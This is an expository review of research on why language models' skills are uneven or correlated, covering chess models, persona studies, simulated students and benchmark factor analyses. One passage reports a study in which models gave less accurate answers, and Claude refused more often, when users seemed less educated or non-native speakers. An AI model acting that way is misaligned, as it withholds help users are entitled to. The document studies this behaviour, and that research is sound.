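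### What writing leaves out

Text records the results of thinking more often than the thinking itself. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, and an essay doesn't show its discarded drafts. The quality of the writing, by contrast, is fully visible in the finished text. A model can therefore learn to write well from the words themselves, but it has to reconstruct much of the reasoning that led to them. Mahowald and colleagues note that people also tend to leave out common knowledge and write about what is new or unusual.

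In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) base a general explanation of uneven abilities on this idea. They define cognitive dark matter as abilities that strongly influence intelligent behavior but leave few traces in training data. Their list includes monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy when a plan fails, learning throughout life, finding new explanations for observations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. People use many of these abilities privately or in unrecorded conversations, and a sudden insight may happen only once.

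In their main example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practicing three chess positions in which one move wins, and ran each request ten times. The models could write the hundreds of lines of code for a working board, but often included positions that are impossible in chess. In interactive sessions, one model kept repeating the same failing approach instead of checking the positions with the chess software it had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to avoid this particular error. They consider the type of failure more revealing, because a person who could write the code would at least check that the page worked.

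Mineault and colleagues argue that progress is fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. This fits the parallel-training explanation well, since it implies that skills rise together only where developers supply what each one needs. But they have only indirect evidence that data is the cause. They surveyed large collections of brain scans and found that most concern vision and language, where models are already strong. Developers do not train language models on brain scans, so this doesn't show that the missing abilities are also rare in text. The researchers also examined 37 tests that companies reported when launching three models, and found that few measured the abilities on their list. This would explain why weaknesses go unnoticed, but not how they arise.

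Very able writers are also rare. If everyone wrote the same amount, the 80 or so people in a million who are at least 3 standard deviations above average in both skills would have written 0.008% of all text. Predicting that text well would barely reduce a model's total error, so it would have little influence on training. The training data would still contain many examples, because 0.008% of a ten-trillion-word collection is 800 million words, or 8,000 books of 100,000 words each. Able people probably also write a disproportionate share of books and scientific papers. Good examples are scarcer for reasoning than for style, because only some of what a brilliant reasoner writes contains difficult reasoning.

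### Learning each skill from a different writer

A model learns from many people, so its abilities could also be more even than those of any one person at the same level. Suppose verbal skill and reasoning follow a bell curve among 10,000 writers, with a correlation of 0.5. The best verbal writer will be about 3.85 standard deviations above average in verbal skill, but their expected reasoning score is only 1.9 above average, and they have about a 1% chance of reaching 3.85 there too. The best reasoner will typically be someone else, with the opposite imbalance. A model that learned each skill from the writer who was best at it would reach 3.85 in both.

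The model's result would be the same if the two skills were unrelated among the writers. So similarly high scores on both skills are not evidence that the model inherited the human correlation, or that it uses one ability for both.

The calculation assumes that the model can tell whom to learn from, that it can acquire the skill from what that person wrote, and that it has the capacity to match the people who are best at it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. A model trained on chess games sometimes did so in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Transcendence* (2024). This can happen when the writers' mistakes cancel out. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues created fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts'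 statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because the errors were spread over many different wrong answers and the correct answer was usually the most common.

Another way is to learn each subject from the people who know it. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both in this way only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

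where r is how well each expert answers a given question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, people have to write more about the things they are better at.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about codes, while a cryptographer does the reverse, so each averages 60% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that gives answers in the same proportions as the text will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both subjects, which is better than either expert's average. If both write equal amounts on each subject, the model will be right only 60% of the time. Even at 78%, the model falls short of the 90% that each expert achieves in their own subject, so having experts write most of the text on their own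 subjects does not guarantee that the model will match them. It could match them by always choosing the most common answer, provided that the experts' answers outnumber the others.

Abreu and colleagues describe a third way, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knew together. The model could then outperform the best expert, but only if it has learned a general method of combining such facts.

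For exceptional reasoning, several of these conditions are likely to fail. If only one writer in a thousand can solve a problem and most of the others make the same natural mistake, the most common answer is wrong. To do better, the model would have to recognize the rare solver from the context or check the solution itself. The solver may also have published only the answer, without the reasoning. Good style is easier to recognize, and every well-written sentence shows how it is done. If pooling took a model to 3.85 standard deviations in verbal skill but only to 1.5 in reasoning, the gap would be 2.35, wider than the 1.9 we should expect in the writer with the highest verbal skill.

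## Does a model's skill follow the skill of the writer it imitates?

If the writer-inheritance explanation is right, a model should reason better when it continues a well-written text than when it continues a clumsy one. To do this, the model has to estimate how able the author is and perform at that level. It also has to use the verbal skill shown in the text (quality of expression, including spelling and grammar) to estimate a skill the text doesn't show, such as reasoning. There is good evidence for the first step, mainly from chess, where every player has a rating, but much less for the second.

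### A chess model that estimates its players' strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

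Estimating the players' strength helps to predict their moves. To check whether the model had learned to do this, Karvonen recorded its internal activity in the middle of games and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the recorded values, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. (With a gap of 500 points, the stronger player should score about 95% of the points against the weaker one.) The probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe fitted to an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, presumably because even random processing preserves some information about the moves.

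A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it played, and also tried subtracting it. The table gives the larger model's score against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win.

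| Starting position | Unaltered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The improvement after a random start is the most informative result. Twenty random moves resemble very weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the model played badly in these games because it was predicting bad moves, and that the alteration restored ability it already had. There was little to restore in games from the standard position, because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already higher than the model could play. The drops after subtraction are weaker evidence because many kinds of interference could make a network play worse, although over 98% of the model's moves remained legal.

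So the same model can play well or badly depending on whom it is imitating. But the experiment tested only how signs of chess skill affect chess play, so it doesn't show whether a model's estimate of one skill affects its performance at another.

### Playing better than everyone in the training data

A model's skill can also exceed that of everyone it imitates. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The first two models reached about 1500, but the third did not rise above its limit. The improvement depended on the **temperature**, a setting that controls how a model chooses among the possible moves. If the model gives move i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

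pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. At lower temperatures it plays the most probable move more often, and near 0 it always plays that move.

Suppose that in a certain position weak players find the best move 40% of the time. In one version of the example, their errors are scattered, with 10% choosing each of six bad moves. In the other, 50% fall for the same tempting mistake and 10% choose another bad move. A model that has learned these frequencies would find the best move as follows:

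| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, removing errors that differ from player to player and reinforcing those that most players share. At a temperature of 1, the model's play is an average of the players' choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average can't be better than the best player if all the players contribute equally in every position.

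In actual games, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found less variety in the stronger groups' moves, so voting had less to correct. They stress that voting only removes errors and doesn't show that a model can produce new abstract reasoning.

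When most writers share an error, the model's accuracy depends on experts writing mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of a set of fictional facts. A model trained on the statements of enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. But even a larger model correctly answered only 34% of questions that required combining two facts from different areas of expertise, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Pooling many writers may therefore improve a model's knowledge more than its reasoning, though the experiment tested only one simple kind of reasoning.

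Low temperature can also conceal writer inheritance. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, a model assigned 86% probability to the correct answer to a sum after a careful passage and 54% after a careless one. At a temperature near 0, it would answer correctly both times, because the correct answer is the most probable in each case. Its score would differ only on questions where the less able writers usually make the same mistake. To detect the effect, researchers should compare the probabilities directly or sample many answers at a temperature of 1.

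### Does a sign of one skill affect performance at another?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether a model extends its estimate of an author to a task it has never seen that author do. They trained a small network on equations by invented authors, with the author's name at the start of each equation. The equations used four operations, each with a right meaning, such as addition, and a wrong one, such as subtraction. Three authors used all four operations. Four others used only three of them, so that the researchers could test what the network predicted for those authors on the fourth.

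In one version of the data, each of the three fully observed authors was either reliable on every operation or unreliable on every operation. The network extended this pattern to new authors, favoring the right answer on the unseen operation for an author who had been reliable on the other three, and the wrong answer for one who had been unreliable. In the other version, each of the three fully observed authors was reliable on only two operations, with little overlap between them. No clear pattern emerged, and the network even favored wrong answers for the most reliable of the new authors.

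This is a small-scale example of the writer-inheritance explanation, since the network's performance on different tasks was correlated only when the performance of the authors in its training data was. But right and wrong answers were equally easy to calculate, so the experiment tested reliability more than ability. To imitate a brilliant mathematician, a model also has to be able to do the mathematics. The experiment also made the task easier by naming the authors, whereas a language model usually has to work out from the text what kind of person wrote it.

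Joshi and colleagues also found that the network had calculated both the right and wrong answers before choosing one. Probes recovered the right answer at least 92% of the time and the wrong one at least 79% of the time, whether or not the author was reliable. As in Karvonen's chess model, the ability remained when the network imitated a weak author.

Experiments on ordinary language models have mostly varied who asks the question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which developers have since replaced.

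All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. The effects were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted against its accuracy. It refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

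These results resemble a model taking on the skill of the writer it imitates, but they have another explanation. The biography describes the person asking, and the model is supposed to answer as someone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters who knew less about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed what they already believed, and so taught the models to give less accurate answers to users who seem less knowledgeable. In some refusals, Claude cited the user's background, which looks more like a judgment about the user than an imitation of a weak writer. The questions also tested knowledge more than reasoning.

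*Lost in Translation* (2026) varied the quality of the request. More fluent requests generally received better responses on writing tasks, but fiction requests with a richer vocabulary tended to receive worse stories. These results compare the quality of two pieces of writing, so they provide little evidence about reasoning. Fluent requests may also get better responses simply because they make clearer what the user wants.

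The evidence from translation favors that simpler explanation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added realistic errors to the instructions for six models. Spelling errors did the most damage, usually because they led a model to do something other than just translate, such as correct the errors in the text, offer several versions or explain the translation word by word. Awkward phrasing had less effect and sometimes helped. If the models had been matching the ability of a weak writer, awkward phrasing should also have hurt, since it is another sign of poor verbal skill.

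None of these studies gave a model the same mathematics problem after a polished passage and after a clumsy but equally clear one, which would test the question directly. Any effect should be modest, because verbal and mathematical skill are only moderately correlated in humans and a short passage is an unreliable measure of its author's verbal skill.

### Models told to act as experts or weak students

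Researchers can also tell a model directly whom to imitate. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which models were more truthful when given the role of a professor, but other research has found that assigning a role can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task.

There is more evidence on weak students, because developers of educational software want to test it without recruiting real ones. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 249 mathematics questions and 240 reading questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b:

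P(right answer) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The average student in each grade has an ability of 0 and is at the 50th percentile.

When given no role, the strong general-purpose models outperformed the average student in every grade. The researchers then told each model to act as an average student in a particular grade. In one version of the instructions, they told it to consider what such a student would choose and why. In the most detailed version, they told it to consider whether the student would be likely to succeed and, if not, to pick the most plausible wrong answer. The instructions changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and instructions matched the average student in both subjects and all three grades.

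A model that faithfully imitated an average student would score at the 50th percentile in both mathematics and reading, so playing that role did not reliably bring the two skills to the same human level. Even if it had, this would not have been strong evidence that a model's skills follow those of the writer it imitates. The instructions specified the student's overall level instead of showing one skill and leaving the model to infer the other, and the most detailed instructions specified when to make mistakes.

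The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, but similar problems appear in later work. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), 15 trainee teachers practiced with "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader who had to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They complained that he sometimes talked too much or was "too smart". *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes findings that simulated students use uniformly complex language and that models told to act at a particular level of proficiency still perform well. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students also make different kinds of errors from real students. To address this, it trains each simulator on one real learner's records instead of relying on a description.

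The simulated students' language and problem-solving are therefore both too good. The model may keep much of its usual competence in both when it plays a role, which is a simpler explanation than a link between the two skills. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) warns against assuming that a role prompt produces student-like thinking. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, reports that real misconceptions are especially hard to imitate.

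### Why correlations between attitudes are easier to reproduce

Language models are much better at reproducing correlations between people's attitudes. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements about society. Some attitudes on different subjects were correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

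The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one statement with an answer and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every ordered pair of statements and all five possible answers, which made 20,160 predictions. From these they calculated a correlation for each pair of statements. GPT-4o's correlations agreed well with the human ones in strength and direction, and the two sets correlated at 0.77. When the researchers kept only pairs of statements with dissimilar wording and meaning, the figure was still 0.72. GPT-4o had therefore learned which attitudes go together among people, and was not just matching similar sentences.

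But GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the strength of these correlations. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. This is probably due in part to the method, which used one typical prediction for each answer. Real people who give the same answer to the first statement differ widely on the second, which weakens the human correlation, and the method left out nearly all of that variation. Suppose GPT-4o predicts answers of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on the second statement for people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the first. These predictions correlate with the first answers at 0.87, even though the predicted answer rises by an average of only 0.3 points for each point on the first statement.

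Ma and Powell also tested whether GPT-4o could predict individuals' answers. It predicted a person's exact answer to a statement 43.5% of the time when given their answers to the three most similar statements. Chance was 29.4%, and a statistical model trained on the human data achieved 47.7%. When given answers to three dissimilar but correlated statements instead, GPT-4o was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the statistical model.

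Attitudes are weaker evidence than abilities because a model can imitate someone's attitudes just by predicting which answers fit that person, but to imitate a strong reasoner it also has to solve the problem. The training text also shows correlations between political opinions more openly than the one between prose style and mathematical skill, because people often state several opinions in the same article and commentators discuss which ones go together. Finally, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict someone else's answers, and a model could correctly predict that good writers tend to reason well without reasoning any better itself after a well-written passage.

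### How assistant training may weaken the effect

Nearly all the experiments on ordinary language models used models trained to answer as a helpful assistant. This training strongly biases a model toward writing as that assistant, so other signs of who is writing should affect its answers less.

The example of careful and careless writers shows how large the change could be. In that example, the two kinds were equally common, and a clumsy passage lowered the odds that the writer was careful from even to 1 to 9. Suppose assistant training has raised the initial odds to 999 to 1 in favor of a careful writer. The same passage then lowers them only to 111 to 1, and the probability of a right answer is 89.6%, compared with 90.0% after an elegant passage. The difference in that probability shrinks from 32 percentage points to less than half a point, even if the model can still imitate both kinds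 of writer as well as before.

The chat format has a similar effect. When a pretrained model continues a clumsily written document, the next sentence usually has the same author as the earlier ones. In a chat, the user writes the question and the assistant writes the answer, so a badly written question is little evidence that the answer will be bad.

Joshi and colleagues provide some evidence for this account. They trained Alpaca, a 2023 model that could already follow instructions, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't produce this improvement. They conclude that the training replaced whatever author the model had inferred with a single truthful one.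 On a second set of misconceptions, though, the share of truthful answers rose from 54% to 59%, which was within the margin of error.

If this account is right, pretrained models should show writer inheritance more strongly than assistants made from them. The clearest effects come from systems without assistant training, namely Karvonen's chess models and the small arithmetic network. But these systems also differ from chatbots in size, training data and task. To isolate the effect of assistant training, researchers would have to give one language model the same polished and clumsy passages before and after that training.

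## Are models that are better at one skill also better at others, and why?

Developers and researchers have published test scores for hundreds of models, so there is far more evidence about differences between models than about one model's imitations of different writers. Models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others. These correlations tend to be stronger than in people, partly because the comparisons include both small, old models and large, new ones. The tests also measure little verbal skill (here, mainly reading comprehension).

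### How strongly models' scores correlate

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models, dating from 2020 to early 2023, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly above the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in humans.

Three factors did better than one general factor under a statistical rule that weighs fit against simplicity. One factor covered comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing a news article. Another covered reasoning, mainly mathematics and abstract patterns. The third covered language modeling, which here means predicting the next piece of text and choosing grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance.

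Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.19 to 0.73) because there were so few models. Language modeling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, with an interval that included zero. One likely reason is that eight of the models were further trained to follow instructions, and these tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. If later training improves one skill and harms another, it weakens the correlation between them.

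Burnell and colleagues recommend caution because three factors fit the data rather poorly. Also, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes of the same model.

Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73, used a much larger sample. They took scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Their last filter compared the models' names and sizes, so it could not detect when models with different names came from the same original. The sample may therefore contain far fewer than 591 independent cases.

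The researchers had expected to find reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge as four separate abilities below the general factor. A statistical model with that structure gave impossible results (negative variances). A simpler one fit well, with a general factor in all 12 tests and a smaller factor that the knowledge and reading tests shared. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Its highest loading, 0.96, was on a set of questions about algebra and statistics.

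Measurement error explains part of the difference between models and people. Random error weakens correlations, and human test scores contain more of it because people get tired and can't answer thousands of questions. A standard correction divides the correlation by the tests' reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not error. Ilić and Gignac report a typical reliability of 0.97 for the models' tests and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. After this correction, the average correlation is about 0.75 for models and 0.6 for people, a gap roughly half as large as before.

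Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, found a similar figure for better-known models. Across about 15 benchmarks (standard tests for models), the median correlation between the same models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. A single shared ability would explain this, but so would a sample in which some models are years older than others.

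### Why mixing old and new models inflates correlations

Suppose we give a vocabulary test to children between 5 and 15 and measure how fast they run. Older children know more words and run faster, so the two scores will correlate strongly, even if vocabulary and speed are unrelated among children of the same age. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with age and the two are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

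Release date and size have the same effect in samples of models. An early model with few parameters is worse at nearly everything than a recent one with many. The correlation between tests A and B that remains after removing the influence of a third variable T, such as size, is

r(AB without T) = [r(AB) − r(AT) × r(BT)] / √[(1 − r(AT)²)(1 − r(BT)²)].

The models that Burnell and colleagues compared ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Size (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. Using the formula to control for size reduces the correlation between comprehension and reasoning from 0.51 to 0.25, which is too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of 29 models. Size could therefore account for much of the link between comprehension and reasoning in this early generation of models.

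Size explains less of the correlations that Ilić and Gignac found. A model's parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. If size affects the tests only through that factor, removing its influence lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. But parameter count is a crude measure of how much a company invested in a model. Half of these models had no more than about 7 billion parameters, and two models of that size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text.

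Epoch AI gives an example of the effect of release dates. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough that some of them can rank differently on different tests.

Adjusting for size or release date can also remove too much. According to the shared-ability explanation, larger and newer models are better at everything because they have more of the shared ability. If so, the correlation that size produces is part of what we want to measure. Psychologists adjust for age to learn how people of the same age differ, but it is less obvious which models count as the same age. The adjusted correlation does still show whether skills go together for any reason beyond general progress.

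### What remains after removing the trend over time

Krakauer adjusted for release date. He collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his main tests: a broad academic exam, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. For each test, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date, then kept only each model's distance above or below the line. A positive value meant the model scored higher on that test than expected for its release date.

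Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in the arithmetic scores and 72% in the science scores, so it correlated with them at 0.69 and 0.85. Progress over time alone would therefore make the two tests correlate at 0.58. Their actual correlation was higher, at about 0.76 if we work backward from his figures. After he removed the trend over time, it was still 0.47.

Across all five tests, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance before the adjustment and 77% after it. These percentages depend on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If k tests all correlate equally at r, the first component accounts for

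[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variance. With five tests, 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, and 77% to 0.71. Human correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 would give 56 to 60%. So the scores of models still go together more closely than people's after we allow for the date, and all ten correlations between the five tests remained positive.

However, the adjustment does not isolate a shared ability. Companies often release a large model and a cheaper small one at about the same time, so models with the same release date still differ in size and training budget. Those differences would make the adjusted scores correlate whether the shared-ability or the parallel-training explanation is correct.

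#### Reasoning and execution

With the trend over time removed, scores on school arithmetic and programming correlated at 0.90, and scores on competition mathematics and graduate science at 0.86, but arithmetic and science correlated at only 0.47. Krakauer calls the first pair execution and the second reasoning. He found the same division when he instead removed the first component from the original scores. The remainders correlated positively within each pair and mostly negatively between the pairs. He concludes that models improve in general but trade off one kind of skill against another.

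The negative correlations are weak evidence for such a trade-off, because the calculation nearly guarantees them. In Krakauer's data, all five tests contributed almost equally to the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five results. The five remainders then have to add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must be low on average. For k tests that contribute equally, the remainders have an average correlation of about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports. The correlations after removing only the trend over time do not have this problem, and none of them was negative.

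The division could also reflect difficulty, since school arithmetic and short programs are easier than competition mathematics and graduate science. Easy tests mainly separate weak models from average ones, while hard tests mainly separate average models from strong ones. Tests of similar difficulty can therefore correlate more strongly even if all the tests require the same ability. A straight line also describes progress badly once scores level off near 100%, and two tests that level off at the same time will share the resulting errors. Krakauer found that a second component was no stronger than in randomly shuffled scores.

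#### Are the correlations weakening?

Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the five tests among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the next six months. He attributes the decline to models becoming more specialized as companies stopped relying on the same method of training ever larger models on more text.

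The later models also scored higher, averaging 80% compared with 59% for the earlier ones. This leaves less room for strong models to differ and may have weakened the correlations, just as easy tests can make abilities seem less correlated among the most able people. Samples of seven are also too small to establish a decline of this size.

For models released from September 2024 onward, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, the figure dropped to 64% on a set of four tests. This could mean that reasoning has begun to separate from other skills, but the result rests on only four models. The average correlation between the tests was 0.43. With four models, a single correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.90 to 0.98, which covers almost every possible value. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not test the result for significance.

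### A study that found separate abilities

In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some abilities people regard as related are almost uncorrelated in language models, which is much closer to Mitchell's conclusion. They grouped 37 tests by how similarly the tests ranked 52 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The size limit was sensible because it kept differences between tiny and enormous models from dominating the rankings.

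Most tests of understanding a text fell into one cluster. Most tests of what Zan and colleagues call analysis, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, fell into another. The three summarization tests each fell into a different cluster. Zan and colleagues say that people, by contrast, can usually analyze and summarize a text if they understand it well.

This comparison includes no human data. The claim is plausible, but such correlations are only moderate in people too, so a fair comparison would need human scores on the same or similar tests.

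Two tests in separate clusters also don't necessarily have a correlation near zero. The study converts each correlation r into a distance, √[2(1 − r)], and groups the closest tests. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated tests and 1.41 for uncorrelated ones. A correlation of 0.45, which is typical of human tests, gives a distance of 1.05, about three-quarters of the way to uncorrelated. Two tests could therefore correlate this strongly and still end up in different clusters if each had closer neighbors.

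The summarization result is particularly hard to interpret. Two of the three tests are in Chinese, one on short news texts and the other on scientific papers, while the third requires a one-sentence summary of an English news story. A model trained on little Chinese text would do badly on the first two however well it summarizes. At least one of the Chinese tests is scored by how many words a summary shares with a human one, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. Burnell and colleagues included the same English test and another English one, and both had high loadings on the comprehension factor (0.91 and 0.85). Their models varied much more in size, though, which would have helped raise the correlation between these tests.

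Among the small models, a test of common sense about social situations correlated at only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other tests of common sense, although all three were in English. By contrast, two mathematics tests correlated with each other at 0.86, and two programming tests at 0.78. The common-sense tests may measure skills that are largely unrelated in small models, or the social test may be poor at measuring small differences between these models.

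Zan and colleagues also analyzed 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters and suggest that results on different tests converge as models grow. The largest cluster grew from 24 tests in the smaller models to 34 in the larger ones. But they report using 37 tests on the smaller models and 52 on the larger ones. If those totals are right, the largest cluster contained about 65% of the tests in both cases, and there was no convergence.

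The study shows that tests named for the same human ability don't necessarily give consistent results for models. It does not show that positive correlations across ability tests are weaker in models than in people.

### One ability, or separate training for each?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation between models. It analyzes scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with scores on at least eight of them. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks with large weights contribute positively, including those for programming, games and advanced mathematics.

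Half is much less than the 90% that Krakauer found with five tests. If the benchmarks counted equally, half would imply an average correlation of at most about 0.5, close to the human figure. The analysis covered a wider range of tasks, including some with images and some in which a model operates a computer, and it left out the oldest benchmarks. Many scores were missing and had to be estimated from similar cases, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

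The second component had high weights for tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own, such as office work on a computer. It had negative weights for visual tasks and for a set of very hard mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only slightly stronger than expected in random data, but the pattern matches what Anthropic is known to have emphasized in these models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

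Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce a dominant first component, so they are hard to distinguish from correlations alone. The "deep" world matches the shared-ability explanation, and a developer in it can only raise the one underlying ability. The "contingent" world matches the parallel-training explanation. Each ability takes separate work to improve, and companies pay for all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

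AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, became better at it than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for.

Claudiness, the second component, slightly favors the contingent world. Anthropic's work on programming and multi-step tasks made its models very good at those tasks. If there were only one ability to improve, that work should also have made the models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it didn't. The analysis itself calls this weak evidence. A shared ability also doesn't exclude specialization, since people with the same general ability still differ in what they have practiced. Claudiness may reflect the skills Anthropic trained for, while the much larger first component still reflects a shared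 ability.

How companies spend their money may be a better clue. Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in specialized tasks and data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvement were enough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that developers can produce a specialist or a generalist by choosing pretraining text that resembles one benchmark or many. But this evidence only shows that targeted training improves the targeted skills. The training could also improve other skills, and companies would still pay for it if the direct benefit were large enough.

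One proposed test is to find a skill so unusual that no developer has trained for it, and see whether models with higher general scores are better at it. The shared-ability explanation predicts that they will be. But outsiders don't know what companies put in the training data, so they can't be sure that a skill is unusual for the models. Tests on which the best models do badly also get more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected, which would make surprising failures seem more common than they are.

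### Giving every model the same preparation

Models can also differ in how familiar they are with a test. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions will usually answer with a letter, while another may have learned the right answer but continue with an explanation or another question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that some model families may seem better than others only because they had more training on the tasks in the tests. They propose training every model on the same relevant examples before comparing them.

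Unequal preparation can distort correlations in either direction. If a model is unfamiliar with one test, it will do worse there than its other scores suggest, which weakens the correlation. But if several tests share a format, unfamiliarity with it lowers all those scores together, which strengthens the correlation. This second effect may have occurred in Ilić and Gignac's data, since nine of their 12 tests came from one collection of multiple-choice exams. On the American history exam, the median score was 79%, but the average was only 65% and scores varied widely. This suggests many models did well while many others did little better than chance.

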